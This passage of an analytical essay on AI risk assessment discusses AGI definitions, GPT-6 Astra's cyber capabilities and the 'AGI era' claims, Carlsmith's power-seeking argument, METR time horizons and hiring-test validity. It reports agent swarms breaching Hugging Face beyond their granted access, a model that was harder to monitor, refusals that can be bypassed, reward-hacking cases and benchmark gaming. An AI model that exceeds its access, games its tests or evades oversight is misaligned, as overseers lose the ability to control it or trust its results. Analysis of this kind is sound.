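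They also accept that they could be wrong about self-improvement, where AI systems speed up AI research without limit, and they support early warning systems for it. They say definitions of AGI would not provide that warning, because a system could qualify as AGI while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without qualifying.

### AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, is mainly about what researchers should aim for. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The most relevant to risk is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for. As with technical debt in software, the postponed work gets harder the longer people leave it.

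The paper lists eight meanings of "generality," including the variety of tasks a system can perform, whether it can learn any task or only perform many fixed ones, and how well it handles data it has not seen before. It also cites an engineering objection from the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Engineers test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system that is supposed to work in any environment has none. A company has this problem if it buys a "general" agent without specifying what the agent will do.

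An obvious reply is to define AGI better. Morris and colleagues separate performance from generality in their grid, and also consider how each level of AI interacts with autonomy and risk. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such efforts might avoid some of the traps, and that they cannot rule out success. But they object to people wanting AGI as a single unifying goal, because they think the field needs many specific goals. They also fear that the cultural weight of "intelligence" and "generality" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define the terms.

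The paper makes a reasonable case against aiming for AGI, but that is not a reason for a risk assessor to ignore how general a system is. Similarly, a city might sensibly decide not to pursue population growth and still need a census to plan its sewers.

### Dangerous abilities can come first

An AI system does not have to match people at everything to be dangerous. Chess programs beat the best grandmasters by examining far more moves, even though their judgement of positions was arguably still worse. Go programs that could beat professionals had a blind spot that amateurs could exploit. Similarly, a model with poor long-term memory might still be extremely good at breaking into computers. Evidence that AI still fails at some human skill is reassuring only if a system would need that skill to do harm.

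The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) takes a similar view of national security. It says the risks emerge as systems gain stronger reasoning, more autonomy and the ability to contribute to research and planning, and do not depend on a single milestone. It also reports a persistent gap between the usual measures of AI progress and the capabilities that matter most to policymakers.

Tying precautions to general intelligence could therefore delay them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, and says that protective measures will become necessary "as we move toward generally intelligent AI systems". That advice is about existential risk, and it would be a mistake to apply the same reasoning to cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, because a system could be capable of either well before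 anyone agreed that it was generally intelligent.

Defenders of the idea of general intelligence can accept this and still argue that dangerous abilities come from broad training. The models that hack well did not have to be built specifically for hacking, and they can also fill in tax returns and edit spreadsheets. If this argument is right, measuring a model's general ability might give some warning of specific dangers.

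### Do the abilities rise together?

If a new model is clearly stronger overall, an assessor has good reason, even before testing it, to expect it to be better at hacking. Benchmark scores share a common factor, and developers train one model on an enormous range of material and try to improve it at almost everything. Skills also overlap, so a model that gets better at finding bugs to fix has probably also got better at finding bugs to exploit.

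But the expectation can be wrong by a large margin. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that GPT-6 Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index at its launch. On one hacking test, Astra scored 100% and Sol 5.5%. On another, they scored 42% and 30%, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

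The jump from 5.5% to 100% doesn't necessarily mean a large improvement in ability. If all the tasks in a test are about equally difficult, a moderate improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. Astra also beat Sol on other general scores, but nobody could have predicted Astra's hacking test results from any of them. Such scores are useful for deciding when to test a model again, but they are a poor substitute for testing it.

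Developers might also try to break the link by removing a dangerous ability and keeping the rest. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, but that changes its propensity to do them. The capability remains available to anyone who gets past the refusals and to approved users, whom OpenAI gives less restricted access.

### Dangers missing from the list

Suppose an assessor tests a model on 20 skills separately. Those skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, but nobody has time to test them all, and both counts are too low if the original list left out a skill.

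A system that plans well makes matters worse because it can look for combinations itself. Carlsmith observes that much of advanced AI's usefulness comes from its ability to find solutions people wouldn't think of. This ability also makes AI systems hard to predict. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to race a boat by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, human judges rewarded a simulated hand for grasping an object, and it learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp the object. These cases are easy to fix once someone notices them, but as a system gets better at finding solutions, its next one becomes harder to anticipate.

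The Hugging Face breach is a more serious example. According to Formosa Deportiva, the models formed swarms of hundreds of agents and worked together on the attack. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman said the incident had surprised him, and that the agents' ability to find one another and coordinate led OpenAI to rethink its approach to safety. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, described the general concern as autonomous systems finding unexpected ways to pursue the goals people give them. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) adds that experts did not see such incidents as a sign that machines were developing a will of their own.

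Supporters of capability testing can fairly reply that a general intelligence score would not have predicted the swarms either. OpenAI might have learned from it to expect a surprise, but not which one. Testers can also set long, open-ended tasks, which test combinations of capabilities without anyone having to list them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers reassess their plans when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or when they automate more than half of AI research. Both milestones are specific enough to observe, and reaching either would take a wide range of skills. Some precautions work even if nobody predicts what an agent will do. An agent with no connection to the payment system cannot misuse it, even by a method nobody has tested, unless it first finds a way to connect.

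A weaker version of the argument from incompleteness is still important: the more capable a system is overall, the less an assessor should rely on having thought of everything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at Astra's launch that as models get more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder". If so, tests that find no problems are less reassuring for a stronger model than for a weaker one, and general ability is a reason to allow a wider margin for error.

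Some people think that no list of dangers is enough for the most extreme case, AI far beyond human ability. If a system could outthink its assessors in almost every field, a list they had written would probably give little assurance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to stop development towards such AI until it can proceed safely, while keeping today's safe applications available.

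### Carlsmith's three properties

A narrow system that was superb at hacking could do great harm, but people could respond in many ways that it had no means to understand or resist. To take control and keep it, a system would also have to deal with people who were trying to stop it. This is why breadth has usually had a central place in arguments about loss of control. Carlsmith makes the same argument while hardly using the word "intelligence". He considers systems with three properties:

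- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

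AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may encode a lot of information about power, but by Carlsmith's definition it is not doing agentic planning unless it chooses its words to further some objective.

The properties matter because power helps with almost any objective. A system is more likely to achieve its goal if it has more money and computing power and nobody can switch it off. A system with strategic awareness can recognise this, one that plans can act on it, and one with advanced capabilities might succeed in gaining power. Philosophers call the tendency of different goals to favour the same means "instrumental convergence".

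Carlsmith builds this into an argument with six steps, each conditional on the ones before. People become able to build such systems at a reasonable cost, and they have strong incentives to do so. It proves much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power, and this loss is an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that all six steps would happen by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

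None of this requires AGI, since a system with advanced capabilities could be worse than a child at many things, as long as it was very good at some that bring power. But strategic awareness does require broad knowledge of how people, institutions and machines behave. Carlsmith's rough standard is that a system could predict, about as accurately as a person, what would happen if it tried to keep people from switching it off. In effect, he asks how much of the world a system understands when it plans, rather than how many tasks it can do.

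One objection is that many intelligent people don't seek much power, so a capable AI might not either. Carlsmith replies that whether they seek it depends on how easy it is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the road to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Training could also produce systems that plan towards a bad goal but never consider seizing power. Carlsmith would welcome this but doubts that it is easy, since the system would have to keep overlooking a fact it could notice.

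He admits that he has not found a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. A system could have all three properties and still not be very threatening. He also worries that people might show that a system plans in some loose sense, then draw conclusions that follow only from a much stricter one. The properties also need not all be in the machine. A criminal could supply the objective and the strategic awareness and use an AI system only for its hacking skill. An assessor who waited for all three to appear in one system would miss this danger.

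In 2021 Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Agents such as Codex now routinely make and carry out plans, and Astra's hacking results suggest advanced capability in at least one field. Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Today's models can discuss what more computing power would do for them, but an assessor needs to know whether they use that knowledge when they plan. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access nobody had given them, though they may only have been pursuing their assigned task. An assessor using Carlsmith's properties at least knows what evidence would settle the matter, unlike one asking whether the agents were AGI.

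### The "AGI era" of September 2026

A few days before Astra's launch, Altman said on a podcast that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term, and that he had been going to call it an irrelevant marketing term. On 3 September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing about the model with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had achieved AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). The launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

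Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes AI chips and is a major partner of OpenAI, announced that AGI had arrived. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes that he had already said so in March. But in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asked which humans Astra was supposed to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose games Astra had nearly mastered with a special harness, called the model meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

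The AGI label itself seems to have had very little effect, though it might once have had large financial consequences. Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would have ended when it reached AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that the companies rewrote the deal in April 2026 so that payments run through 2030 whatever progress OpenAI makes. The older contract reportedly defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, which differs from the test in OpenAI's charter. The two companies apparently preferred a test they could measure when serious money depended on the result.

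No regulator had to act on Brockman's statement either. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review before release was voluntary and that Europe had no pre-release check. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, judged that Astra's ability to operate ordinary software much as a person does gave businesses a more immediate reason to care about it. A month or so later, Altman said that Astra was not an existential threat. The AGI label attracted attention and may have helped OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Otherwise, the episode went much as Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted, and it fit their warning that AI companies would have enormous incentives to declare that they had built AGI.

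OpenAI concluded that Astra could potentially find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, which meant that the model reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. During testing, Astra had found and used two such flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's precautions addressed this particular ability. It slowed the release to add safety testing when it first determined that the model might reach the threshold. It later limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers, as Fried reports.

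This is a point in favour of capabilities, though it is only one case. OpenAI had already attached a rule to the cyber threshold and had no comparable rule for AGI, so unsurprisingly only the cyber finding triggered anything. But rules like that are easier to write for hacking, because testers can check whether a model has broken into a system. OpenAI published no demonstration that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, and its launch materials left out GDPval, its own test of such work, as Tech Trenches notes. On Artificial Analysis's version of that test, Astra did worse than its predecessor.

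The cyber rating did not cover everything that worried people about Astra. OpenAI also tested whether the model could evade oversight, which scores for breaking into browsers do not measure. The company found the model harder to monitor than it would have liked and called the decline serious.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, less than three months after Astra's launch, Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Enforcing such a limit would require a measure of general ability that rival companies accepted and could not easily game. At launch, the existing indices gave conflicting results on whether Astra was even an improvement on the model before it.

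## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can finish take people. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of computing tasks, have an agent attempt the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the agent fails half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart of these horizons for signs that progress is speeding up or tapering off.

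A 12-hour horizon measures how hard a task an agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and one is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, one nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a 30-fold improvement.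 Software can mark all 170 tasks.

METR paid engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses an estimate.

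According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers then choose a harness for the model, fix any obvious problems using a small set of practice tasks, and run the agent about six times on each real task. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

P = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the test-theory formula from the first section with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. A computer searches for the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. To get the horizon for any other success rate p, we can rearrange the formula:

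t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80%, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6

In a March note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, or 0.097 of the 50% figure. Setting (1/4)^(1/β) equal to 0.097 gives a slope, β, of about 0.6, which means each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On this curve, Opus 4.6 would succeed on 81% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

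*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate would then halve with each extra 12 hours, like a radioactive substance with a 12-hour half-life. It would succeed on 80% of tasks of length t when

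0.5^(t/h) = 0.8,

which makes t about 0.32h. For Opus 4.6 that would be 3 hours 51 minutes, more than three times the 80% horizon METR found. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comes much closer to the prediction. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's figures of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.36.

Some of the apparent gap between newer models' strong performance on long tasks and their unexpected failures on short ones comes from METR's method. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the fitted curve. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon, the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the assumed results were strictly better.

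Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. This noise tends to raise the 50% horizons of the best models and to lower 80% horizons. To correct for it, METR added more noise, measured the effect and extrapolated backwards, though it warns that the result is very uncertain. The table shows how much the choice of analysis matters for Opus 4.6. Some of the figures are calculated from percentage changes that METR reports.

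| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m | 0.10 |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 51m | 0.12 |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7h 38m | 1h 16m | 0.17 |
| Same slope for every model | about 8h 20m | about 1h 36m | 0.19 |
| All runs under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9h | just over 2h | about 0.24 |
| Constant failure rate (prediction) | 11h 59m | 3h 51m | 0.32 |

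None of these versions reaches 0.32, so a constant failure rate is probably too simple for Opus 4.6. But the contrast with Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be mostly noise, because the version that best predicted results on tasks METR had held back uses one slope for every model, which makes the ratio the same for all of them.

Tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, which better explains the remaining gap. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a two-hour task would learn more from the agent's record on similar tasks than from its horizon.

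### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They were more confident in this trend than in any model's exact horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

In January 2026 METR replaced the original set with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but had measured human completion times for only five of the 31.

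Models soon outgrew the new task set as well. Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, a gap of nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The set had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provided little evidence of where Opus 4.6 would start failing consistently. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

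Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Four successful attempts at a 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts, and in the original study about half of the attempts at tasks longer than a minute failed. In the online discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone replying on METR's behalf says that collecting the existing human times, which are still incomplete, took several researcher-years.

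Automatic marking causes another problem because developers also train models on tasks that software can mark, rewarding them for correct answers. In a January note on the method's limitations, one of its main creators at METR (2026) explains that any test marked this way could also be used to train models. To avoid overestimating how well models do real work, METR would need tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, and these are difficult to make.

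On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

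METR also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Its staff did not consider any of the proposed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, the critic of AGI milestones discussed in the previous section, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The evaluation-design result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many human proposals METR's staff would consider useful, since most first ideas for an evaluation are probably not very good. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about extending the horizon trend to work that software cannot mark.

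METR has also tried measuring agents in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, which METR valued at roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up an already highly optimised version. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

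This requires no pass mark and includes the cost of running experiments, which time horizons leave out. But METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain and has used only one contest. An agent might do much better or worse on a project that people had spent less time optimising.

### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity. One of his main objections is that the tasks are unrealistic, based partly on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Software can mark the answers to all the tasks, which leaves less room for value judgements. None of the tasks involves working or competing with other agents. Few require an agent to use a limited resource carefully, and in very few does a mistake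 have severe consequences.

METR accepts these differences but disagrees about what follows from them. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This is good evidence that the trend isn't confined to the cleanest tasks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because software had to be able to mark even the messiest of these tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, a much less impressive result than a week-long horizon would suggest.

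Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, whom he describes as METR's peers. The original study used 286 successful attempts on the tasks longer than a minute, and most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Such people might be unusually fast, which would make the horizons too short, but they were also new to each project, which would have slowed them down.

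The second effect can be very large. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of work for someone who already knew the project. METR therefore advises readers to think of a horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

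In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much the human times affect the results. METR leaves out failed human attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours. Including these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

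Witkin's objection is therefore much stronger against an exact horizon than against the trend. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grew with the length of the task would be a bigger problem for the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, which could have changed the doubling time.

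### Human time and the 50% mark

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but object to using human time to measure their difficulty. A task can take a person a long time because it requires a lot of typing or looking things up, which a computer can do quickly. Other tasks, such as simple spatial reasoning, take people very little time, but an AI can fail at them.

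METR agrees that human time is a "very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. It is still a fairly good guide across METR's whole set of tasks, accounting for 83% of the variation in models' average success rates in the original study. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, using the data to estimate how difficulty rose with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily at most lengths but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

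Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But if tasks that take humans half an hour are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take two minutes, some of the doublings represent much less progress than others. They recommend publishing the relationship between time and difficulty alongside the horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

In May 2026, after Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's measurements, Marcus added in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate was a low bar. He pointed out that there was plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at 80% or 95%, and that a chart based on 50% success did not address reliability. He is clearly right for many uses. METR similarly wrote in its January note that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth handing to an AI.

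METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks or their marking. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. METR can calculate an 80% horizon, but it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement. Reading Opus 4.6's curve at 95% gives about five minutes, but that figure depends heavily on the shape METR chose for the curve. METR expects high-reliability horizons to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. This expectation is plausible but untested.

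### Specific capability or general ability?

Marcus insists that the chart covers software development and "Not general intelligence". We can't tell from the formula alone whether he is right, because it gives each agent a single ability number, as the formula behind Epoch's index does. The main difference is that METR ties a task's difficulty to something outside the test, the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian explain that Epoch can combine many more benchmarks because it doesn't need human times, but that its scores are harder to interpret.

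The results are also closely related. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months, close to what METR has found. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from models' results alone and then converts it to human time, so researchers could predict how long new tasks would take people without timing anyone.

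This makes a horizon look like general ability measured in hours. But as with the correlations between benchmarks, part of the match may reflect the models' release dates. A stricter test is whether one model has similar horizons on different kinds of work, and often it does not. METR found fairly similar horizons for maths and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on it. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

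The choice of tasks affects the measured horizon even within computing. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the early set had very few tasks in the two-to-four-hour range and that most of those came from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests. When METR removed the public tasks from its evaluation of Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell by 40%, mainly because of a few machine learning tasks on which it had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspected that the model was just good at that type of problem.

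A time horizon therefore mainly measures how well an agent does self-contained computing work with a checkable result. That is much broader than the ability to find flaws in a browser but much narrower than general intelligence. METR chose its original tasks to resemble work that could help agents do AI research, so the horizon is most relevant to the risk that AI will speed up its own development. Even there, it leaves out much of the judgement needed to decide what to research. To assess a different risk, such as an agent making fraudulent payments, testers would need to build a set of tasks around that risk and could not assume that the software horizon carried over.

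## Whether general ability predicts performance at work, in people and in AI

Employers faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. They can test an applicant's general intelligence or have the applicant try out part of the job. Psychologists have been comparing the two approaches for about a century.

### McClelland's objection and the reply

In 1971, the US Supreme Court ruled in Griggs v. Duke Power against an electricity company that made workers pass general aptitude tests before they could move to better jobs. The tests excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that the tests were related to the work. Two years later, the Harvard psychologist David McClelland argued in *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973) that psychologists had oversold such tests. He thought the tests mainly predicted school grades, which had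 little to do with success at work. People with higher scores did tend to have better jobs, but he attributed much of that to social class, since children from well-off families were more likely to get both.

Applicants to the police in Massachusetts had to know words like "quell", "pyromaniac" and "lexicon". McClelland thought the police should instead follow officers around, list what they do and test applicants on a sample of it, just as a driving test checks whether a person can drive.

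Some of his evidence was weak. He compared eight straight-A students from his classes in the late 1940s with eight who had barely passed, and by the early 1960s he could not tell the two groups apart by their careers. Sixteen people are far too few to show that grades don't matter, and all of them had already got into a good university.

In *A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence* (1991), Gerald Barrett and Robert Depinet examined McClelland's claims and found only limited support for them. In the studies they reviewed, grades and test scores predicted performance at work, and social class did not account for the link. They also found little evidence that the "competency" tests McClelland favoured predicted performance any better. McClelland's simpler idea, testing people on a sample of the job, has held up well.

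### How well hiring tests work

Psychologists judge a hiring test by its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and a later measure of how well they do the job, usually a supervisor's rating. At 0 the scores are useless for prediction, and at 1 they predict performance perfectly. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, someone with an above-average score has a probability of

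1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of being an above-average worker, where r is the coefficient. That comes to 60% when r is 0.31 and 67% when r is 0.51. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's review of 85 years of research (1998) was the standard source for two decades. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) then re-examined the estimates and lowered most of them.

| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
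|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Schmidt and Hunter still recommended starting with general ability. The tests are cheap, and employers can give them to people who don't know the job yet, which they can't do with a welding test. Employers could also add a second method, such as a work sample, and Schmidt and Hunter estimated that this combination had a correlation of 0.63 with job performance. General tests predicted performance much better in professional and managerial jobs (0.58) than in unskilled ones (0.23). Their main explanation for why general ability predicts performance was that people with more of it learn more about the job, and learn it faster.

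The estimate for general ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31 mostly because of a dispute over range restriction. Employers only see how well the people they hire perform. If they hire only high scorers, their staff's scores are all close together, so the correlation with performance looks weak even when the test is good. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent 1,036 men to train as pilots regardless of their scores on a set of aptitude tests. Robert Thorndike reported in *Personnel Selection* (1949) that the combined score had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training across the whole group, but only 0.18 among the 136 men who would have met the standard in force later in the war.

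The usual correction is

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among people in the job, R is the estimate for all applicants, and U is how widely applicants' scores vary compared with those of the people in the job. Suppose r is 0.31. If applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, R is 0.44. If they are only 1.1 times as spread out, R is 0.34.

Schmidt and Hunter's figure depends on applying a correction factor of about 1.5 to every study. Sackett and colleagues objected that most of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had chosen by other means. Those people's scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores, so the correction was much too large. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth (2023) replied that selection narrows the range of scores somewhat in these studies too, so leaving out the correction must underestimate validity. They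 have a point, and the true figure may be somewhat above 0.31. But when Sackett and another group of colleagues (2024) looked only at studies from this century, they got 0.22. The lower figure for work samples comes instead from a larger 2005 review of the evidence.

General ability predicts performance at work, as Barrett and Depinet maintained, but testing people on the content of the job seems to work at least as well. These coefficients also mostly measure how well tests predict supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor may give high ratings for years to someone who would panic in an emergency that hasn't happened yet.

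### Pilots and trainee doctors

To captain an airliner in the United States, a pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying and must pass a written exam and a practical test. In the practical test, the examiner asks questions and then has the candidate fly a set list of manoeuvres. A candidate who fails any one area fails the whole test. Each type of large aircraft or jet needs its own rating, so a pilot rated for the Boeing 737 needs another rating to captain an Airbus A320.

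After passing, captains must return at least every six months for a proficiency check or a simulator session, with at least one full check a year. Simulators let examiners see how a pilot handles an engine failure during take-off without endangering passengers. Airline pilots also need to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

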